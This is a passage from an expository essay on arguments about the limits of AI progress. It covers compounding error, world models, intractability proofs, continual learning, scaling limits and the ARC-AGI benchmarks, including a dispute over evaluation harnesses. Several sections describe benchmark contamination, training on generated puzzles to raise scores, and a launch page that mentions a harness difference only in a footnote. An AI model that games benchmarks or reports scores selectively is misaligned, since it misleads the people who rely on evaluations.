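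The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Suppose the model or the software around it catches and repairs 99 percent of the errors. The rate of lasting errors falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a lasting error rises from 0.004 percent to about 90 percent, although the model still writes one token at a time. But a fixed repair rate only postpones the decline, and at 100,000 tokens the chance is back down to about 0.005 percent.

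Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests replacing the assumption that errors are permanent with a model in which a system that goes off track has some chance of recovering at each step. If a system that is on track has a 1 percent chance of going off at each step, and one that is off track has a 20 percent chance of recovering, then in the long run it is on track about 95 percent of the time, however long the task. This model suits tasks in which only the final state matters, such as repairing a program, but not tasks in which a single slip, such as sending money to the wrong account, is irreversible. Miranda proposes to test which model fits systems that work with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each step, but reports no results.

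LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also reject the idea that every token matters equally. They cite a study in which only about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. Call these the key tokens. The rest follow from grammar and the words nearby, and the model should get them right almost every time once it has enough context. If there are *k* key tokens, the formula becomes

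P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*key and *e*non are the two error rates. With 90 key tokens in an answer of 1,000, a 1 percent error rate on those and none on the others, the chance of success is 40 percent instead of 0.004 percent.

That is a large improvement, but if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent, the decay is still exponential. An answer of 10,000 tokens would have 900 key tokens and succeed about once in 8,500 attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or even stops growing, because a book-length argument involves a limited number of important decisions. If it stops growing, reliability no longer depends on length. But this is a hypothesis, and it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the share of key tokens is small and stable. They concede that nobody has measured the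 number of key tokens and both error rates on a single benchmark.

Real errors can also accumulate faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with repetitive tasks that have one right answer at each step. Accuracy over the whole sequence stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero more steeply than an exponential curve. The error rate per step had to grow with the length of the sequence to fit this pattern. In the fitted model, the number of extra steps needed to double that rate ranged from seven to about 230. These tasks are unlike most work, since the language model had no checker and nothing to gain from thinking again, but they show that dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not always support a more optimistic conclusion.

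*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole outputs. It counts an output as acceptable if its distance from the correct one is below some limit. For a program, the distance might be the number of tests it fails. The paper also assumes that adding more text never reduces the distance. This assumption suits a finished answer, where an early mistake remains, but an agent working on a program can reduce the distance by fixing a faulty line so that fewer tests fail.

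The argument therefore depends on whether a person or a system can detect the errors. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one helps when the mistakes are slips, because different attempts slip in different places. Arbuzov and colleagues note that this raised accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points without any retraining. Sampling does not help when the model lacks a fact, since every attempt then goes wrong in the same way. LeCun's argument does not prove that autoregressive models cannot do long tasks, but it gives a good reason to expect trouble in long tasks where a wrong step looks right for weeks, as a mistaken assumption in a business plan might.

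### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's redesign is based on a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state (Brown University, 2026). A system with a good world model could predict the results of different sequences of actions and choose one that reaches its goal. LeCun thinks such a system would have to learn from video, sound and scientific measurements as well as text.

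Nobody can predict every detail of a video, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Yann LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) therefore compresses each scene into a description that omits unpredictable detail, and predicts only that description. PPC Land reports that a video model of this type made much larger prediction errors when objects in a clip violated basic physics, which suggests it had learned something about how objects behave. Other researchers have used the approach to plan simple robot movements.

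LeCun's main evidence that text is not enough is that a child, he calculates, has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes by the age of four, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large language model. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one video frame is nearly the same as the next. People who are blind from birth also develop general intelligence, so large amounts of visual data can't be necessary for it, though hearing, touch and the ability to act on things may be. LeCun's stronger argument is that a teenager learns the basics of driving in about 20 hours. This argument is about how efficiently a system learns, so it would be a problem for language models whatever data they used.

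World models are also subject to compounding error. A plan of 50 imagined actions feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so an early mistake spoils the later predictions. LeCun proposes two remedies. The first is to plan at several levels, so that no single plan needs many steps. Someone travelling from New York to Paris, for example, decides to fly long before deciding how to get round a person on the pavement. The second is to carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again. Both are sensible, but an agent built on a language model can use them too, by breaking a job into parts and checking each result. LeCun may still be right that world models would be better for robots, but his formula doesn't support that claim, because it applies to any system that predicts step by step without checking.

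### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim, that no method of any kind could learn to behave like a human being from examples in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every machine-learning method that exists or ever will. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. She also has a limit K on the size of the program she can store. Her task is to find a program A, within that limit, such that

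Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*|/|B| + ε(*n*)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B*ₛ* is the set of those a human might show in situation *s*. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that guesses at random will be right 5 percent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin may be small, and may shrink as the situations become more complicated, but no faster than some power of *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The program can fail most of the time and still meet this requirement. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the task is intractable even on these very generous terms.

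In complexity theory, which studies how hard computational problems are, an algorithm counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The field's most famous open question, P versus NP, is in effect whether many problems long considered extremely difficult have an easy solution that nobody has found (Quanta Magazine, *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge*, 2023). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

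The proof shows that a fast learner would also solve an NP-hard problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem starts with a source of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. If Ingenia had a fast method, one could treat the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best of them clearly beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. Since that would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

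Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built within the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They still hold this view. Van Rooij and Guest published another paper in 2026, and Radboud University quotes van Rooij warning psychologists not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof, which uses the distribution D in two senses. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof depends on the second meaning because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. It therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution,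 which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It leaves open whether a fast method can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no machine can learn to label the photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

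Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and what they see consists of objects and surfaces rather than random dots. A learning method with suitable inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some patterns over others, can use that structure to do well on such data, even if it fails on data designed to defeat it. Neural networks for images succeeded partly because their design suits pictures. Children presumably rely on such biases too, since they learn to behave like human beings in a few years but would learn nothing from the output of a good cipher.

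Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour precisely enough for mathematics and then showing that it contains something unlearnable. One possibility is people's ability to carry out any algorithm, given pen and paper, including algorithms whose results look random. Guerzhoy replies that learning such an algorithm may be easy if the examples include the intermediate steps. If they leave the steps out, the problem may become unnatural, like predicting an encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

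Even if the repair worked, the argument would face another difficulty. Ingenia has to imitate people, while most definitions of AGI require only that a machine match human abilities. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving a problem, whether or not a human would have solved it that way. A machine could do accountancy even if it deviated from human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

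### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hardness assumptions behind such arguments became less secure in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, states it as the claim that, for some ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(ε*n*) time, which means there is some exponential rate of growth that no algorithm can beat. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and hundreds of later results depend on it.

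The new algorithm takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps, according to a blog post by the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026). This grows more slowly than any exponential, but much faster than any polynomial. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 variables. P versus NP therefore remains open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, and so does the question of whether NP-hard problems have fast solutions. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues assumes only that they do not, so the new algorithm leaves the theorem and its gap unchanged.

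The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes how much can be concluded from the learning problem's NP-hardness. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time solution (if the usual assumption is true), but it does not establish how much longer a solution must take. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. That conclusion requires a further assumption about how fast the running time grows, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the standard one. The claimed refutation does not make the learning problem any easier in practice. Anthropic's own paper states that nothing follows for solving logical formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

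The episode also shows the risk of drawing conclusions from unproved hardness assumptions. In an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said he was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had correctly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated. Most experts are more confident that P differs from NP, with good reason, but that is also unproved.

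### Learning after training

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that current AI systems do not improve on the job. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for his podcast. He rates their work at about five out of ten. A new human assistant might do no better in the first week, but Patel argues that an assistant learns his tastes, notices what failed and is much better after six months, while the model starts afresh each day.

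He compares this to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a new student who has never touched the instrument. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play from them, because much of the skill lies in adjustments nobody can put into words.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training, which models with fixed parameters mostly lack. It is separate from sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while developers train large models on more than 10 trillion, about a hundred thousand times as many. Even if a model could update its parameters after training, with current sample efficiency it might need thousands of examples of Patel's preferences, more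 than he has.

Games make it easy to measure how much more practice programs need than people. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league after studying a large collection of human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, roughly 1/2,600 as much. The game also keeps changing, and some leading players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly worked out how to beat it, while it could not adapt to them.

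A system that needs more data than a person to learn a task can make up for this when the data is easy to generate, as in games or mathematics, where a computer can produce millions of problems. Data is harder to get for psychotherapy, of which few recordings exist, or for a merger negotiation, which happens once and in private. Some sceptics conclude that a system that needs thousands of times more data than a person will never catch up in most occupations, because the occupation will have changed before there is enough data.

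Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models are trained. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say, when they should learn to predict what will happen. A squirrel that jumps for a branch and misses learns from the result, whereas a language model that gives bad advice normally gets no feedback on what followed. Sutton wants agents that have goals and learn from the results of their actions throughout their lives, with no separate training stage. In a message to Gary Marcus, published by R&D World, he praised Marcus's long campaign to point out the limits of language models. Sutton's 2019 essay on the power of computation, *The Bitter Lesson*, recommended methods that learn for themselves over methods that depend on human knowledge. R&D World treats his message as a reversal, but he can consistently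 put a model that imitates human writing in the second group.

The best reply is that models do learn after training, though not by changing their parameters. A model that reads five examples of an unfamiliar format can usually produce a sixth. Patel himself noticed that by the end of a long session, a model had often grasped what he wanted from an essay, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. The obvious remedy is to make sessions longer or keep notes between them. Some models can now take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, but that is only about ten working days of continuous speech. Beyond that limit, the software running the model has to compress the record or save parts of it in files the model can search.

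How well notes work depends on the job. A programmer's knowledge of a project is largely in the code and its documentation, so an agent that reads them can recover most of the previous day's context. A salesperson's feel for when a customer is about to walk away is harder to write down. Memory tools also depend on the model saving the right information. But notes have some advantages over human memory. A company can copy a file of lessons to ten thousand agents in a second, and a manager can read the file and correct mistakes.

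Engineers could continue training a model while people use it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new disturbs the parameters that held something old. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to write its own study material from a passage and then train on it. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the text in view, rose from 33 to 47 percent, but when it repeated this with one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used a model that could see a demonstration to teach the same model without it, and found that it could learn several skills in turn with much less forgetting. These laboratory results involve small numbers of tasks and are a long way from an assistant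 that improves over six months at a company, but they make it hard to argue that fixed parameters are an essential feature of neural networks.

The gap between the number of words people hear and the number models read is also weaker evidence against present methods than it seems. Developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, so a method that learns inefficiently may still be cheap per copy. The trillions of words also teach the model law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no adolescent knows. And humans start with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. But inefficient learning remains a problem for skills on which little data exists.

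A system with fixed parameters can evidently make discoveries, at least where it can check its own work. In late 2025, sceptics could still argue that no language model had ever had a correct new idea in any field, despite having read almost everything. They took this as proof that the models could not go beyond their training. But in May 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved the 80-year-old "unit distance" problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the proof was the first by an AI good enough for mathematics' top journal. The algorithm for 3-SAT followed in October.

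Patel's argument is stronger than the one about new ideas because it concerns employment, where a lack of lasting memory matters most, as it did for Henry Molaison. Patel is sceptical about timing but does not think the obstacle is permanent. He guessed in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as easily as a human by about 2032, and he expects a sudden jump in usefulness when it does, since copies doing different jobs could pool what they learn. Sutton's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that a model built to imitate text is the right starting point. But reinforcement learning on top of such a model already gives it goals and consequences of a kind, at least until training stops.

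### Diminishing returns to scale

If more data and computing power could overcome every weakness, poor sample efficiency would matter less. Marcus and other sceptics reply that the gains from scale are running out. Researchers describe those gains with scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. The loss is the sum that training tries to make small, averaged over the words predicted. A common form of the law is

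L(C) = L∞ + *a* × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, *a* is a constant and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that α was about 0.05. To halve the reducible loss at that rate, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is about a million.

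The figure depends heavily on how one fits the curve. Kaplan and colleagues left out L∞ and treated all the loss as reducible. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included it and also found a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Its results imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes about 90 times the computation. This is far less than a million times, but each further halving still multiplies the computation by the same factor.

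Marcus objects when Sam Altman speaks of scaling laws as if they were properties of the universe. In October 2025, Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society that they are observations like Moore's law, and that Moore's law stopped holding. R&D World reports that he cited Meta's Llama 4, which did worse than the trend suggested, and GPT-5, which he called "just okay". He is right that the laws are observations, since no theorem requires loss to keep falling as a power of computation. But nobody has proved when it must stop falling, and two disappointing releases could have many causes.

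A language model's loss is only loosely related to its ability, partly because most words are easy to predict, and predicting them shows little about whether a model can reason. In one study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, models' uncertainty on the 9 percent of tokens classed as key had a correlation of −0.96 with their scores on practical tasks. For the other 91 percent, there was practically no correlation. A small fall in average loss could therefore accompany a large improvement on the key tokens, or none.

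LeCun's own formula also shows how smooth, modest gains in accuracy at each step can produce what looks like a sudden leap in what a model can do. Take a task of 1,000 steps in which any error is fatal. If training cuts the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of success rises from 0.004 percent to 0.7 percent, more than 150 times higher. The leap partly depends on what one measures, as van Rooij and colleagues say of claims that new abilities "emerge" with scale, but it is real for someone who wants the whole task done. Anyone who uses compounding error to argue that models are bound to fail should also accept that small reductions in error are extremely valuable.

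### What reinforcement learning changed

All these laws describe the first stage of training, predicting text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This gave developers two further ways to use computing power, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning for each question, and both worked. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet, who had long argued that larger models alone would not produce general intelligence, called 2024 the turning point because systems could now adapt to a new problem while working on it. The new approach quickly achieved a lot on his own puzzles, after years of scaling the first stage had achieved little.

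The sceptics who predicted that scaling the first stage would not be enough can fairly claim to have been right. Their opponents can reply that it did not matter, since the same companies found another way to improve the same kind of network. Greg Brockman adds that the stages help each other. He told an interviewer in 2026 that a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes when it tries things for itself, so it learns faster from reinforcement.

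Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. A model trained to predict text learns from every token, but a model that generates 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and then learns only whether its answer was right gets at most one bit of information. Companies could increase reinforcement learning ten-thousandfold at modest cost because they began with very little, but they can't repeat that. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in 2025 that another ten-thousandfold increase would need five times the electricity the world generates in a year. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that the 2025 method could keep scaling unchanged. However, it assumes that engineers won't find a way to get more information from each attempt, such as by scoring the intermediate steps, and they have strong reasons to look for one.

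### Data, chips and energy

One limit is the supply of human text for training. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also use private data, video and text written by models. Model-written text works best when a computer can check it, so a shortage of human text is a more serious problem for law or history than for programming.

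Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in making models run efficiently, gives the fullest argument about hardware in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He argues that computation is physical, and that moving information between memory and processor takes time and energy that no design can eliminate. He thinks that the chips used for AI reached their best performance for the money in about 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then eight, then four, and they cannot go much lower. Because chips are no longer getting much better and steady progress requires exponentially more of them, Dettmers expected one or perhaps two more years of useful scaling. He also thinks that AGI would have to do physical work, for which data is slow and expensive to collect.

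Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu accepts that there are physical limits but thinks the industry is far from them. He points out that recent large training runs had used only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that better software could recover a good part of the rest. The models people were judging in late 2025 had been trained on older, smaller clusters than the ones then under construction. Astra, with its more than 100,000 processors, came out nine months later.

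Energy and chip supply do not seem to be immediate limits on training. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 it would be feasible to train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. How much that would improve the model depends on which scaling law is right. The reducible loss would fall by 37 percent with an exponent of 0.05 and by about 75 percent with an exponent of 0.15. If computation kept growing at the same pace after 2030, training would soon require a noticeable share of the world's electricity, and companies would have to rely on better methods or slow down.

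Dettmers's argument is strongest as a forecast that progress from making models larger will slow around the end of the decade, though the slowdown may come later than he predicts. It does not show that AGI needs more computation than the world can supply, because nobody knows how much AGI needs. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that general intelligence is possible on very little power, but does not show that anyone knows how to build a system that efficient.

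## Tests on problems the systems have not seen

Researchers can test directly how well present systems cope with unfamiliar problems, which none of these theoretical arguments settles. Sceptics distrust high scores on familiar problems because the scores may reflect memory. A student who gets full marks on a leaked exam may understand the subject or may have memorised the answers. Language models are trained on much of the internet, including many test questions and discussions of how to answer them, a problem researchers call contamination. Even if a model's training data did not include the exact questions, its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar ones.

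The ARC-AGI series is the longest-running attempt to avoid the problem. Chollet began it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it is now in its third generation.

### Grid puzzles

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern, let objects fall as if under gravity, or delete everything except the largest shape, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). For example, if the scattered blue squares in each first grid lie in a heap at the bottom of the second, the test taker has to work out that the squares fall and draw the result for a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that each task has its own rule and assumes only what children know by about the age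 of four, such as that objects persist. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

For years, larger language models barely raised the scores. GPT-3 got 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 75.7 percent within the test's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote at the time that the result showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, which are meant to teach the format.

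ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to combine. For example, a small key in one corner might show which colour stands for which operation, and the solver has to interpret it before changing anything else. People take about five minutes over such a task, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first set, and at least two members of the public solved each task. The best models scored only a few percent at first. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent by itself and 54 percent with a harness from the company Poetiq that made it check and refine its answers. The harness raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent in November. The test is now close to saturation, the point at which the top systems score too high for it to distinguish them.

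Some of this progress may come from a subtle kind of contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models the puzzles as grids of numbers, without telling them which colour each number stands for. Yet when the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily the private tasks, which the foundation keeps off the internet. Even without those tasks, a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train on the reasoning and repeat, until millions of examples cover most of the rules that anyone is likely to think of. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, and say that they can't measure how much it helped.

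Cognizant trained a model from scratch on ARC data alone, and after about four hours on one chip it solved roughly 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model has 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model, and cannot write a sentence. A high score on these puzzles is therefore evidence of general ability only if the system was not built or heavily trained for them, and outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to be sure of that.

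### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with simple video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover this, notice a small picture in the top left corner, guess that the aim is to copy it, and line up the container before pouring. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

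The score depends on how many moves the player makes. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI makes, its score for that level is

S = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above full credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Because of the square, pressing keys at random until something works earns almost nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. If it needed twice as many moves on those three levels, it would score 10 percent.

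The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Humans can therefore solve 100 percent of the games collectively, but a typical person fails some of them. The baseline *h* is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so a score of 100 percent is well above what an average person would get.

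At launch every leading model scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's review of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the game cd82, Opus identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on a paddle and ball that did not exist. A sceptic would expect this behaviour from a system that relies on memory, and at the time it was good evidence that the best models could not cope with unfamiliar problems.

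The evidence changed within months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the record rose from 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8, and then to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

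### The dispute over what a model may remember

A language model retains nothing between requests, so a game harness must resend anything from earlier turns that the model is to use. On each turn, a reasoning model writes private reasoning and then a visible reply. The foundation's original harness resent the replies but discarded the reasoning. It also deleted the oldest part of the game's record whenever the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture contains 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 40 pictures.

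The foundation kept the harness plain because researchers can write much of their own understanding of a game into a harness, and the score then measures their understanding instead of the model's. With a harness designed at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of one game that it could not play at all without the harness, but on another game it scored zero either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores from such harnesses do not measure progress towards AGI, because a real AGI would not need help designed for the task.

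OpenAI objected in July. Its engineers had been puzzled that a model able to finish Pokémon FireRed did so badly at these games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the poor performance to the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move, using only its past moves and brief notes. Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. The first kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and the second, called compaction, summarised the older part of the record instead of deleting it. On the public games the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, so the foundation's argument against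 harnesses made for one task does not apply to them.

The foundation replied that it tests every company's model the same way to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The aim is reasonable, but identical treatment can still favour one product over another. If one model's useful working appears in its visible reply and another's appears in its private reasoning, a harness that saves only the visible reply will handicap the second.

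The foundation tested Astra in two setups, and it now reports both kinds of score. The standard harness saves the notes that a model chooses to write in its visible reply. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools for keeping private reasoning and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent. It did better there at "none" (35.2 percent) than at "low" (17.5 percent), possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

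OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced the higher number, comparing 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent and mentioning the difference in harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement in two months. Some criticism was also overstated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW notes that it uses documented features that any developer can use, and other companies have their own adapters.

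By late November the list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results* showed several models near 100 percent, without saying which harness each had used. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, separates most of them:

| Model | Released or tested (2026) | Provider adapter (%) | Standard harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5 | 49.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7 | 81.2 |
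| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100 | 70.3 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's listed score of 99.1 percent almost certainly comes from an adapter too, because Faisal reports that the best score on the standard harness is Fable 5.2's 81.2 percent. The top model also changes, from Fable 5.2 on the standard harness to GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter.

The adapter score is the better guide to what a customer can get done, and its conditions are closer to those of the human test, in which the testers kept their memories between moves. The standard score also measures how well a model chooses what to write down for a successor that will know nothing else. That skill matters in long jobs, where any record eventually grows too long for a model to take in. Neither score shows that a model improves with experience over weeks, since even the adapter preserves only what Astra worked out during one game.

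Smaller and open models score very low on these games. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8 percent, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4 percent, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8 percent. All three score between 57 and 79 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The gap suggests that skill at the older puzzles did not carry over to the games, though the list doesn't give the harness for these models either, and some of the strongest open models have no score. Tufa Labs did far better with an open system built for the test, which anyone can download and run offline. It won the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56 percent. By the foundation's own reasoning, though, such a system is poor evidence about general intelligence.

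### Fewer moves than people

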